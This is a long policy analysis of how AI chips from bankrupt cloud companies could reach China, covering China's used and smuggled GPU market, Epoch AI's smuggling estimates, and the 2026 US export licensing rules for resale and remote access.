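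Even an honest and thorough check only establishes where the servers are that day, and a company can sell them a month later. Officials usually have to arrange visits with the host government, so the company may hear of a visit and prepare for it. Inspecting the hardware also doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet. Inspectors would need customer contracts and logs to find that out. C4ADS recommends meaningful checks on users after a sale and says that companies should treat compliance as a continuing duty. Both would cost more than occasional visits, and in Supermicro's August 2025 audit, which was such a follow-up check, the auditors were allegedly shown a warehouse full of fake servers.

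### What a liquidator would inherit

No company with such a known gap appears to have gone into liquidation, so what follows is inference from these two cases and the rules. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud goes bankrupt, and its import records show 1,000 servers but the liquidator finds 600.

The liquidator's first concern would be money. At $280,000 each, the missing 400 servers would have cost $112 million, and creditors would want to know where they went. Insolvency could therefore help export enforcement, because a liquidator can usually demand the company's books, question its directors and trace payments to affiliates, and in many countries must report suspected misconduct. BIS's inspectors have fewer powers in Malaysia than the liquidator. A lender that had accepted the servers as collateral would also have reason to pay for the search, especially if some of the 600 turned out to be replicas.

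The liquidator might stop searching early, though. If the directors have left the country and the buyer was a shell company, the liquidator could easily spend more on lawyers than the creditors would recover. Nobody would then have a financial reason to continue, even if the servers were in China. The liquidator also has no general duty to tell BIS that the servers are missing.

If the neocloud obtained all 1,000 servers by lying about who would use them, the violation may extend to the 600 it kept, and the liquidator might need BIS's permission to sell those too. The missing servers are a warning sign that BIS could later hold against the liquidator, so a careful liquidator would ask BIS before the sale. Others might prefer not to check the inventory against the records, since doing so could only delay the sale and lower the price.

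The Entity List would add only limited protection. It restricts shipments, including spare parts, when a listed company is the buyer or user, but it generally does not prohibit others from buying what the company already has. If a company like Megaspeed failed, its liquidator could therefore look for buyers, subject to the ordinary license requirements for the chips and the rule against dealing in goods from an earlier violation. Repairing the servers before the sale could be harder, because the parts would need a license that BIS would presumably refuse.

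The sale could destroy much of the evidence. Before the bankruptcy, one company is responsible for all 1,000 servers, and the manufacturer's records link each serial number to it. Suppose the liquidator sells the remaining 600 to four brokers in mixed lots, with a contract that says only "used GPU servers, as is". A year later, investigators find one of the 1,000 in Shenzhen. They can't tell whether it was among the 400 already missing or the 600 that the brokers bought. The former directors can blame the brokers, and each broker can blame the directors or the other three.

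A sale of the whole company would preserve more, since the same legal entity would keep the servers, the contracts and the duty to hold export records, which generally lasts five years under the EAR. Megaspeed's history suggests this has limits, because it remained the same legal entity through two changes of owner and there is still no agreement about who controls it or how many GPUs it has. New owners can also truthfully say they don't know what happened before they bought the company.

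A liquidator could avoid most of the confusion by photographing and testing every server, recording its serial number and those of its GPUs, and attaching the list to each sale contract. For 600 servers, this might take a few technicians a week or two. The list would help honest buyers prove what they own and help investigators determine which servers disappeared before the bankruptcy and which disappeared after. It would not show where a server went next, which electronic tracking is meant to do.

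## China's market for used and smuggled GPUs

The United States barred sales of the H100 to China before the chip launched, but China does not forbid anyone to buy, sell or repair one. Traders there need only pay the proper taxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), which draws on interviews with middlemen, users and repairers, also reports that the trade Washington considers a black market is legal in China. Sellers can therefore advertise, and researchers can count them, but an advertisement rarely shows whether a chip was new or used when it entered the country.

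### Dealers and buyers

Many of the people offering chips don't have any. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), an October 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, follows a trader who flew to Shenzhen in August to look for B300 servers. He heard that an owner was staying at a hotel, went there, and found 40 or 50 middlemen waiting. Two months later he still hadn't made a sale. But in September another broker saw at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers in three Hong Kong warehouses.

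Prices have risen so fast that sellers can profit by breaking their contracts. In one trader's example, a seller agrees to deliver a B300 server for 7 million yuan, and by the time it arrives other buyers are offering 13 million. Even after paying a 30 percent penalty, the seller gains by switching buyers:

13 million − 7 million − (0.3 × 7 million) = 3.9 million yuan

The trader told Caijing that every B300 available for immediate delivery came from a broken contract. Caijing warns that buyers would struggle to enforce such contracts and that brokers who help bring in smuggled servers could face charges in China as accomplices.

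Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that many of China's largest technology companies keep Nvidia hardware off their books for fear of US sanctions. Smaller operators buy the servers and rent them out. One investor told Caijing that her data center in Guizhou province had about 512 H200, 64 B300 and 128 H100 machines, all rented to one large internet company.

Universities and research institutes leave better records of their purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals, and the chips were often a small part of a large, mixed order. Only one of the four published examples is a completed purchase of a named GPU,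 in which a research institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s. In another, Shanghai Maritime University had asked for two A800s, a slower version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, but had not yet awarded the contract.

China's military also buys Nvidia chips. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a supply network of 374 companies. US restrictions caused shortages, but controlled GPUs kept appearing in the military's records after each round. OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026) describes defense-linked universities that tried to buy or rent H200s.

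Some chips may pass through China to other restricted countries. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor also claimed to have Russian and Iranian customers. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate their reach, so these claims are weaker evidence than procurement contracts or customs records.

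### Repair and rebuilding

Around a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing AI chips by July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. One firm in Shenzhen could fix up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another could fix up to 200 a month. Both worked mainly on H100s, but also on A100s and other models. They tested software, repaired fans, traced faults in circuit boards and memory, and replaced broken parts. GamersNexus found independent shops that salvage components from dead boards, so even a broken GPU has some value.

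People in the industry told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At full capacity, the two Shenzhen firms would fix 8,400 chips a year:

(500 + 200) × 12 = 8,400

That would be enough to maintain about 17,000 to 42,000 chips. The range is only a rough guide to how many banned chips China has, because the firms may not always be busy and some of the chips they repair entered the country legally.

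Other companies take the chips out of old servers and build new machines around them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* cites a report by the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes that demand for used A100s and H100s surged as firms rebuilt them into systems for inference, or running already trained models. Inference can use less precise arithmetic than training, so an old chip with a lot of memory is still useful. An A100 has up to 80 gigabytes, and developers can keep using Nvidia's software on it. Buyers accept that the chips become less reliable with age.

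### Chips already in China and chips from abroad

Many of the used A100s in China may have entered the country legally. The A100 was on the market for more than two years before the ban, and according to TechPowerUp, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, bought many chips of that generation before then. Nvidia also sold the slower A800 and H800 in China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. If one Chinese data center sells such chips to another, China gains no computing power, although repairing them can keep it from losing some.

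The H100 was never on open sale in China, so the H100s in Shenzhen's repair shops were probably smuggled. Their presence there is poor evidence that smugglers bring in used chips, because they could have arrived new and worn out in China. Reuters' sources said some H100s had been running around the clock there for years.

The most direct report of used chips reaching China from abroad came from The Information in December 2025. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) says The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled overseas and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not comment. If the report is right, the chips had been installed somewhere before they reached China, but someone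 may have bought them new to smuggle them.

There is therefore good evidence of a large domestic trade in used chips and of large-scale smuggling, but very little evidence that used chips are being smuggled. This may be partly because investigators have not looked for them. Customs records and seized pallets usually identify a chip's model, but few public accounts give its earlier history.

Many more unwanted chips went on sale outside China in November 2026. After BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to accelerators, sellers began offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers with Chinese customers, according to people who spoke to CNBC. One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge came directly from the new rule. Like liquidators, these owners had a lot of chips to sell at short notice, though as far as is known they were not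 insolvent. The reports do not identify the buyers.

### What the chips cost

In 2023, traders in Shenzhen were offering A100s for about $20,000 each, roughly double the usual price, according to TechPowerUp. A year later, the shortage seemed to have ended. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that Chinese data centers charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States.

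Newer chips became much more expensive in China in 2026. Pan and colleagues attribute the rise to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling, including the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder in March. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* summarizes Financial Times interviews with traders a few months later. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) gives the latest figure.

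| Date | Price of an eight-GPU B300 server in China | US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan ($590,000) | about $500,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | about $400,000 | OODA Loop |
| October 10, 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | about $550,000 | Caijing |
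| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | a fifth to a sixth of the Chinese price | Ferreira |

These are mostly asking prices for immediate delivery, and buyers willing to wait could pay less. Caijing saw a September 8 contract that priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan, with delivery in four to eight weeks. That month, sellers wanted more than 15 million yuan for one in stock. Even so, the price gap between China and the United States was much wider at the end of 2026 than at the start. The November sell-off may have widened it, since Stan reports that rental prices dipped as data centers elsewhere in Asia looked for American customers.

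Old chips also became more expensive. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Each server holds eight chips, so this is up to $10,250 per A100. Analysts compare chip models using H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An A100 is worth about 0.315 H100-equivalents, so Chinese buyers were paying up to about $32,500 per H100-equivalent for used hardware. A new H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 outside China at the time, though without the rest of the server.

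If used H100s sold in China at the same price per unit of computing, a smuggler who bought one from a liquidator for the hypothetical $12,500 used earlier could resell it for $20,000 more. Freight, bribes, brokers' commissions and any customs seizures would reduce that profit.

### Why buyers still want old chips

Age lowers a chip's value mainly because older chips are more likely to break down. The larger Shenzhen firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair. That is 14 to 27 percent of the price of a used A100 in June 2026, so a repair was usually worth paying for. Before prices tripled, the same repair could have cost more than half of the chip's value, and it might have made more sense to use a broken A100 for parts.

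Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips for their Chinese owners. Elsewhere, a buyer can usually get a faulty GPU replaced under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Losing that warranty matters a great deal to someone paying $2.5 million for a new B300 server. The lack of support is a weaker deterrent to smuggling old chips, because a four-year-old H100 from a bankrupt company would have no warranty left in any country.

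Legal imports should reduce demand for old chips, but they have been small and unreliable. The United States allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, to resume in July 2025. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. According to Digitimes, this led the companies to look for used A100s and H100s.

Something similar happened with the more powerful H200 in 2026. Chinese customs officials held shipments at the border early in the year, and resellers were offering H200 servers at 50 percent above the official Chinese list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Washington had approved some sales by then, but Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that Beijing was still not letting Chinese AI companies buy them. Small legal shipments of Nvidia chips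 had begun under tight terms by September, according to Fadilpasic's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026).

Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace those restricted by export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

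The most detailed public estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The paper estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025. Epoch gives a 90 percent probability that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

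Epoch built two models of the same quantity, one starting with chips that left the lawful supply chain and the other with chips on sale in China. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The spread of the results gives the range.

The diversion model starts with a list of cases from indictments and news reports that adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of these and the GPUs apparently missing from Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90 percent of the list. Epoch discounts both, assuming that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs. It then reduces the total by about 20 percent to account for inaccurate reporting.

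The last step is to allow for cases that nobody has discovered, by dividing by the share of smuggling that has become public. Epoch's central assumption is 25 percent. A simplified version with the midpoint of each range, in thousands of H100-equivalents, goes like this:

Supermicro: 141 × 0.75 ≈ 106
Megaspeed: 111 × 0.5 ≈ 55
All other cases: about 30
Total after the 20 percent reduction: 191 × 0.8 ≈ 153
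Divided by a 25 percent detection rate: 153 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate is uncertain. In the simplified version, lowering that rate from 80 percent to 10 percent raises the estimate from about 190,000 to about 1.5 million.

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors but spoke to only 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores but spoke to only 11. Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit on sales per dealer for April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20 and one dealer reportedly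 sold almost $400 million worth of chips. Epoch also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scales the total up to include the rest. For example, if 75 dealers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000, and the total number of smuggled chips would be about 183,000.

This model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch combines the two models by averaging their random draws, and it gives more weight to the diversion model because its cases include specific quantities. Despite that weighting, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. This is because both models produce a few very large values, and averaging spreads their influence over more of the results, which raises the median.

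### How reliable the estimate is

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch bases it partly on detection rates for other crimes, which it puts at about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that smuggling through companies resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, since catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument for a higher rate than that of drug seizures, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch also gives its range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

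Averaging also makes the final range narrower than either model's range. That would be justified if the models' errors were independent, but both rely on the same journalists, and some of the same chips probably appear in each. If reporters consistently exaggerate the trade, both models' estimates will be too high.

Caijing's account of Shenzhen illustrates how dealer counts can greatly exaggerate the supply, since 40 middlemen may all be trying to sell the same few servers. Epoch's low estimate of 204 chips a year would be far too high for the trader who sold none. On the other hand, reporters would probably miss a company that arranges its own smuggling, because it has no need to advertise.

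Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It considered small purchases from resellers through shell companies and large purchases by real cloud companies that sent some of the chips on to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

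ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS work to 2025. Epoch compares the results in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), from ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

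The estimates differ more in the types of chip they assume than in the number of chips. Epoch thinks that smugglers handled more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024, and that about half of the chips in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation. The agreement gives Epoch's figure only limited support, because Epoch's resale model draws heavily on CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could be lawful trade that the two countries record differently,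 for instance if servers travel through Hong Kong. Still, a figure of 180,000 through Malaysia alone makes a total of several hundred thousand more plausible.

None of these estimates separates used chips from new ones, and the largest cases on Epoch's list involve new servers from manufacturers. A rise in smuggling of chips sold in liquidations would therefore be hard to detect in the totals.

### What liquidations could add

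The scale of the risk depends on how many chips come up for sale and what share smugglers obtain. Nobody has data on that share for liquidated chips, so the inputs below are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose one neocloud fails and sells 20,000 H100s, slightly fewer than Northern Data had, and 10 percent of them end up in China:

20,000 × 0.10 = 2,000

That is 0.3 percent of Epoch's median of 660,000, so it would make almost no difference to China's total.

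Now suppose that a wide bust forces companies to sell 2 million H100-equivalents, and 5 percent go to China. The share is lower here because much of the hardware would belong to large companies whose clusters would probably stay in place.

2,000,000 × 0.05 = 100,000

A total of 100,000 would be 15 percent of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, 34 percent of the low end of its range, and about 6 percent of the high end. It would be about a fifth of what Epoch thinks smugglers moved in 2025 alone. A bust of this size would be extraordinary. By Epoch's figures, the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so about one in 11 would have to come up for sale.

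The apparent losses at Company-1 (about a fifth) and Megaspeed (37 percent) were higher than either assumption. But both companies attracted attention because their servers seemed to be disappearing, so an ordinary liquidation should lose a much smaller share.

Older chips are also harder to smuggle unnoticed, because it takes more servers to supply the same computing power. By Epoch's conversion rates, 100,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 40,000 eight-GPU servers if they were all A100s, 12,500 if they were H100s and fewer than 6,000 if they were mostly Blackwell chips. The A100s that a failed company is most likely to sell piecemeal are therefore the least efficient way to add computing power in China. A few thousand Blackwell servers from a newer neocloud could add as much as all of those A100s.

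Liquidated chips might also replace other smuggled chips instead of adding to them. That seemed unlikely in late 2026, when Chinese buyers were paying five times the US price and still could not find enough servers. But in a worldwide slump, Chinese companies might also need fewer chips, and the price gap that makes smuggling profitable could shrink just as the largest number of used accelerators came up for sale.

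## Licensing rules of 2026 applied to used and liquidated chips

Liquidators and honest bidders have to follow the licensing rules, even though a smuggler who buys chips from a failed neocloud intends to ignore them. In January 2026, BIS made some sales to China easier. In November it made sales in five other countries harder, and many sales abroad that used to need no license now need one. Neither change helps a liquidator much, and the January policy is almost useless for chips that have already left the United States.

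### Licenses for five more countries

Before the November 2026 rule, a company in Texas could ship H100s to a Malaysian buyer without a license if the buyer had no Chinese parent and the seller knew of no prohibited use. Since November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a license to export or reexport such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and to transfer them within any of those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Shipments already on their way could arrive without a license until December 21, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of research by the firm SemiAnalysis.

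The license requirement depends on where the chips are going and who will receive them, regardless of what the seller knows. A Malaysian liquidator needs a license even for chips that the failed company lawfully imported without one.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as whoever ships or transfers the chips reports the transaction. The exemption gives American buyers an advantage in a hurried sale. US agencies are supposed to decide on a license application within 90 days, though some take longer. If resale prices fell by about 3.6 percent a month, like the H100 rental prices that Feeley cites, servers worth $10 million would be worth about $9 million after three months. A Malaysian bidder would have to allow for that loss and for the chance that BIS refuses the license. An American company with a Malaysian subsidiary could offer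 $9.5 million and take the servers the same week.

The exemption covers only that sale. If the American company later sells the servers to a Malaysian firm, the resale is a new in-country transfer and needs a license.

A liquidator in Kuala Lumpur may not know these licensing rules. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that the Malaysian government was preparing an advisory for data center operators after the United States blacklisted companies there. Insolvency accountants are also part of the audience for such advice, because one who has never bought a GPU could end up selling thousands of them.

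### Data centers with Chinese customers

For years, a Chinese company could rent accelerators abroad that it could not legally import. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and repeated that position in 2014. Wiley says the November 2026 rule narrows this exclusion considerably but does not abolish it.

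BIS did this by regulating the hardware. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers controlled chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The license is for moving the chips or changing their use, although AIAIAI.FYI's description of the rule as treating remote access as an export is a useful shorthand. The control applies worldwide, so it covers a data center in Norway as well as one in Malaysia.

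According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. For the two chips most likely to appear in a liquidation, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 A100s

The H100s would fill 95 ordinary servers, and the A100s 300. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS counts together "linked data centers", which are sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one.

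Many small liquidations would still fall below the threshold. Genesis Cloud, for example, probably had no more than a few hundred H100s. Under this control, a German buyer could rent out that many to Chinese customers without a license, unless it linked them to a larger fleet. The threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models abroad, since that takes far more than a few hundred H100s. But it leaves small secondhand fleets available to Chinese users with more modest needs.

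The control also applies if a data center later changes its customers. Suppose a Norwegian company buys 1,000 H100s from a liquidator to serve European customers. A year later, a Chinese AI developer offers to rent all of them. The change of use is an in-country transfer even though the chips don't move, so the Norwegian company needs a license before it accepts. The rule binds whoever holds the chips, including a secondhand buyer that never dealt with Nvidia or signed a promise to follow US law.

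Rebuilding the chips into new machines doesn't remove the controls either. Under *de minimis* rules, the EAR often don't apply to foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster says companies cannot rely on those rules for these chips. If a workshop in Thailand takes the GPUs out of a failed company's servers and installs them in its own, the control still covers the GPUs.

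The rules make an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. An administrator selling to a data center would have trouble checking that the chips will be used this way, because an H100 that runs a recommender system can later be used to train a language model.

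Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 to keep serving them, or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews these applications case by case. A neocloud that depends on one large Chinese customer could lose most of its revenue if BIS refuses, and might then fail. Its liquidator would face the same restriction, since running the data center until a buyer appears could mean continuing to serve that customer. The rule could therefore cause some insolvencies and then make the hardware harder to sell.

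The control appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. An American company could buy 2,000 H100s at a Texas auction, keep them in Texas and rent them all to a company in Beijing without exporting a chip. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. If the bill becomes law, BIS could regulate rentals like this one.

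### Buyers with Chinese parents

The older license requirement for buyers with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country applies to any number of chips. If a German administrator sells one H100 server to the German subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, the sale needs a license.

BIS would probably refuse to license a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. The January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026) keeps a presumption of denial for these sales, even for chips that BIS might now allow into China. A company in Beijing can therefore apply to receive H200s from the United States and get a case-by-case review, while its Frankfurt office faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. In the policy, BIS does not explain why it treats them differently. Perhaps it wanted each approved chip to go to a place and user it had examined, but a Chinese company with a legitimate need for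 servers in Frankfurt is worse off than one that wants them in China.

BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The dispute over Megaspeed's ownership shows that this can be difficult. An administrator with three weeks to close a sale will usually check the company register and ask the buyer to sign a statement about its ownership. These steps are sensible, but the license requirement still applies if the statement is false. The administrator could owe a civil penalty, although BIS would have much less reason to pursue someone who had asked and been deceived.

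### Selling H200-class chips to China

The January 2026 policy offers a lawful way to sell some accelerators to China, which a liquidator might hope to use. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H100, which has the same TPP and slower memory, also qualifies, as does the A100. Blackwell chips such as the B300 exceed both limits.

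By the summer of 2026, BIS had approved H200 purchases by several of China's largest technology companies. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July that ZTE had joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the approved buyers.

If a Chinese internet company offered the best price for a Texas bankruptcy trustee's 2,000 used H100s, the trustee would have to meet several conditions before BIS would drop the presumption of denial.

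The first is testing by an independent laboratory, which must check the chips in the United States and confirm that they perform at or below the specifications in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It can choose a sample from the batch to test. Used chips should pass, because a worn or faulty GPU is unlikely to run faster than its data sheet. The trustee might have to pay for a larger sample if the servers came from several suppliers or someone had modified them.

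The conditions on supply fit used chips less well. An applicant must show that its exports will not delay existing or new orders from customers in the United States or divert factory capacity from them. The capacity condition is easy to meet because used chips have already been made. The condition on orders could be harder to meet if an American company also bid for the same 2,000 GPUs and lost. The trustee would argue that a losing bid is not an order, but BIS might disagree.

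The applicant also has to show that, for each model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau does not exceed half of what American customers have received since that model went on sale. The H100 would almost certainly meet this test, because so many went to American data centers and lawful exports to China have been so small. But the trustee would need Nvidia's sales figures to prove it, and Nvidia has little reason to help someone compete with its own H200s.

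Finally, the trustee would need the Chinese buyer to describe its physical security and its procedures for keeping military users off the machines, and to list the customers in China and seven other places who would use them remotely. A large internet company could supply all this, but a Shenzhen broker buying to resell could not, because it would not yet know who the users were.

BIS seems to have written these conditions for manufacturers. It expected the policy to produce about 100 more license applications a year, and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. Nvidia may be able to fill in a form in that time using data it already has, but a bankruptcy trustee would more likely need weeks and a specialist lawyer.

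The policy is almost useless for selling chips that are already abroad. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and the Federal Register notice keeps the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers. A Malaysian liquidator who applied to sell H100s directly to China would therefore expect a refusal, regardless of the chips' condition or the buyer. In theory, the liquidator could ship the servers to the United States, have a laboratory test them there and apply to export them to China, which the published conditions don't expressly rule out. But this would take months, and BIS could still refuse after the liquidator had paid for the freight.

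The presumption of denial also covers resale within China. If Alibaba buys H200s under a license and later wants to sell them to another Chinese company, the sale is an in-country transfer, which BIS would normally refuse to license. Chinese sellers have little reason to apply, because Chinese law lets them sell the chips and American inspectors can hardly check. H200s exported lawfully in 2026 may therefore supply China's secondhand market in a few years, without smuggling but in breach of US rules.

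### The government's reasons and industry's objections

BIS gives military reasons for the November 2026 rule, as it did for the original chip controls, and also mentions cyberattacks and disinformation. Because a rented chip can train a dangerous model just as well as an imported one, the bureau calls the control on data centers "a logical extension of existing controls". It says the five countries present an unacceptable risk of diversion, and it threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

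The decision seems to have come from above the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The timing was also political. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

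Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country account of the diversion it suspects, and questions whether better enforcement of the old rules would have achieved more than new licenses. Public evidence of diversion through Malaysia and Singapore is fairly strong, given the Earthmade charges and the gap in Malaysia's trade statistics. None of the cases described so far went through Indonesia or Brazil, although Megaspeed imported some of its GPUs into Indonesia.

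The effect on enforcement is harder to judge. Smugglers won't apply for licenses, so BIS will mostly learn about honest buyers. But the license requirement should make smugglers easier to prosecute. Before November, investigators who found a failed neocloud's servers with a new owner in Johor had to show that someone had lied, that the owner had a Chinese parent or that the chips were bound for China. Now they can ask the seller for the license.

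AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since BIS issued the rule. Part of this was intended, because the government wanted Chinese companies to stop renting these chips. But it would harm the United States and its allies if the data centers then failed or stood idle for lack of other customers.

Companies also worry about their past conduct. Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of older data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. If some of those data centers broke the earlier rules, their chips may be tainted, and later sellers on the secondary market who know about the violation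 could also be liable.

The rule could also increase smuggling. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may move their training back to China and keep running finished models abroad. That would require more chips in China, so a company that rented H100s in Malaysia in October might buy smuggled ones by spring. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that would be more than a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range but well above its central estimate.

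BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers, so either could change.

### Warning signs and General Prohibition Ten

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars going ahead with a deal despite knowing of a past or planned export violation. It covers selling, buying, financing, storing, transporting, repairing and using the goods. In a neocloud's bankruptcy, it could therefore apply to the trustee, the auctioneer, the lender, the warehouse operator and the buyer.

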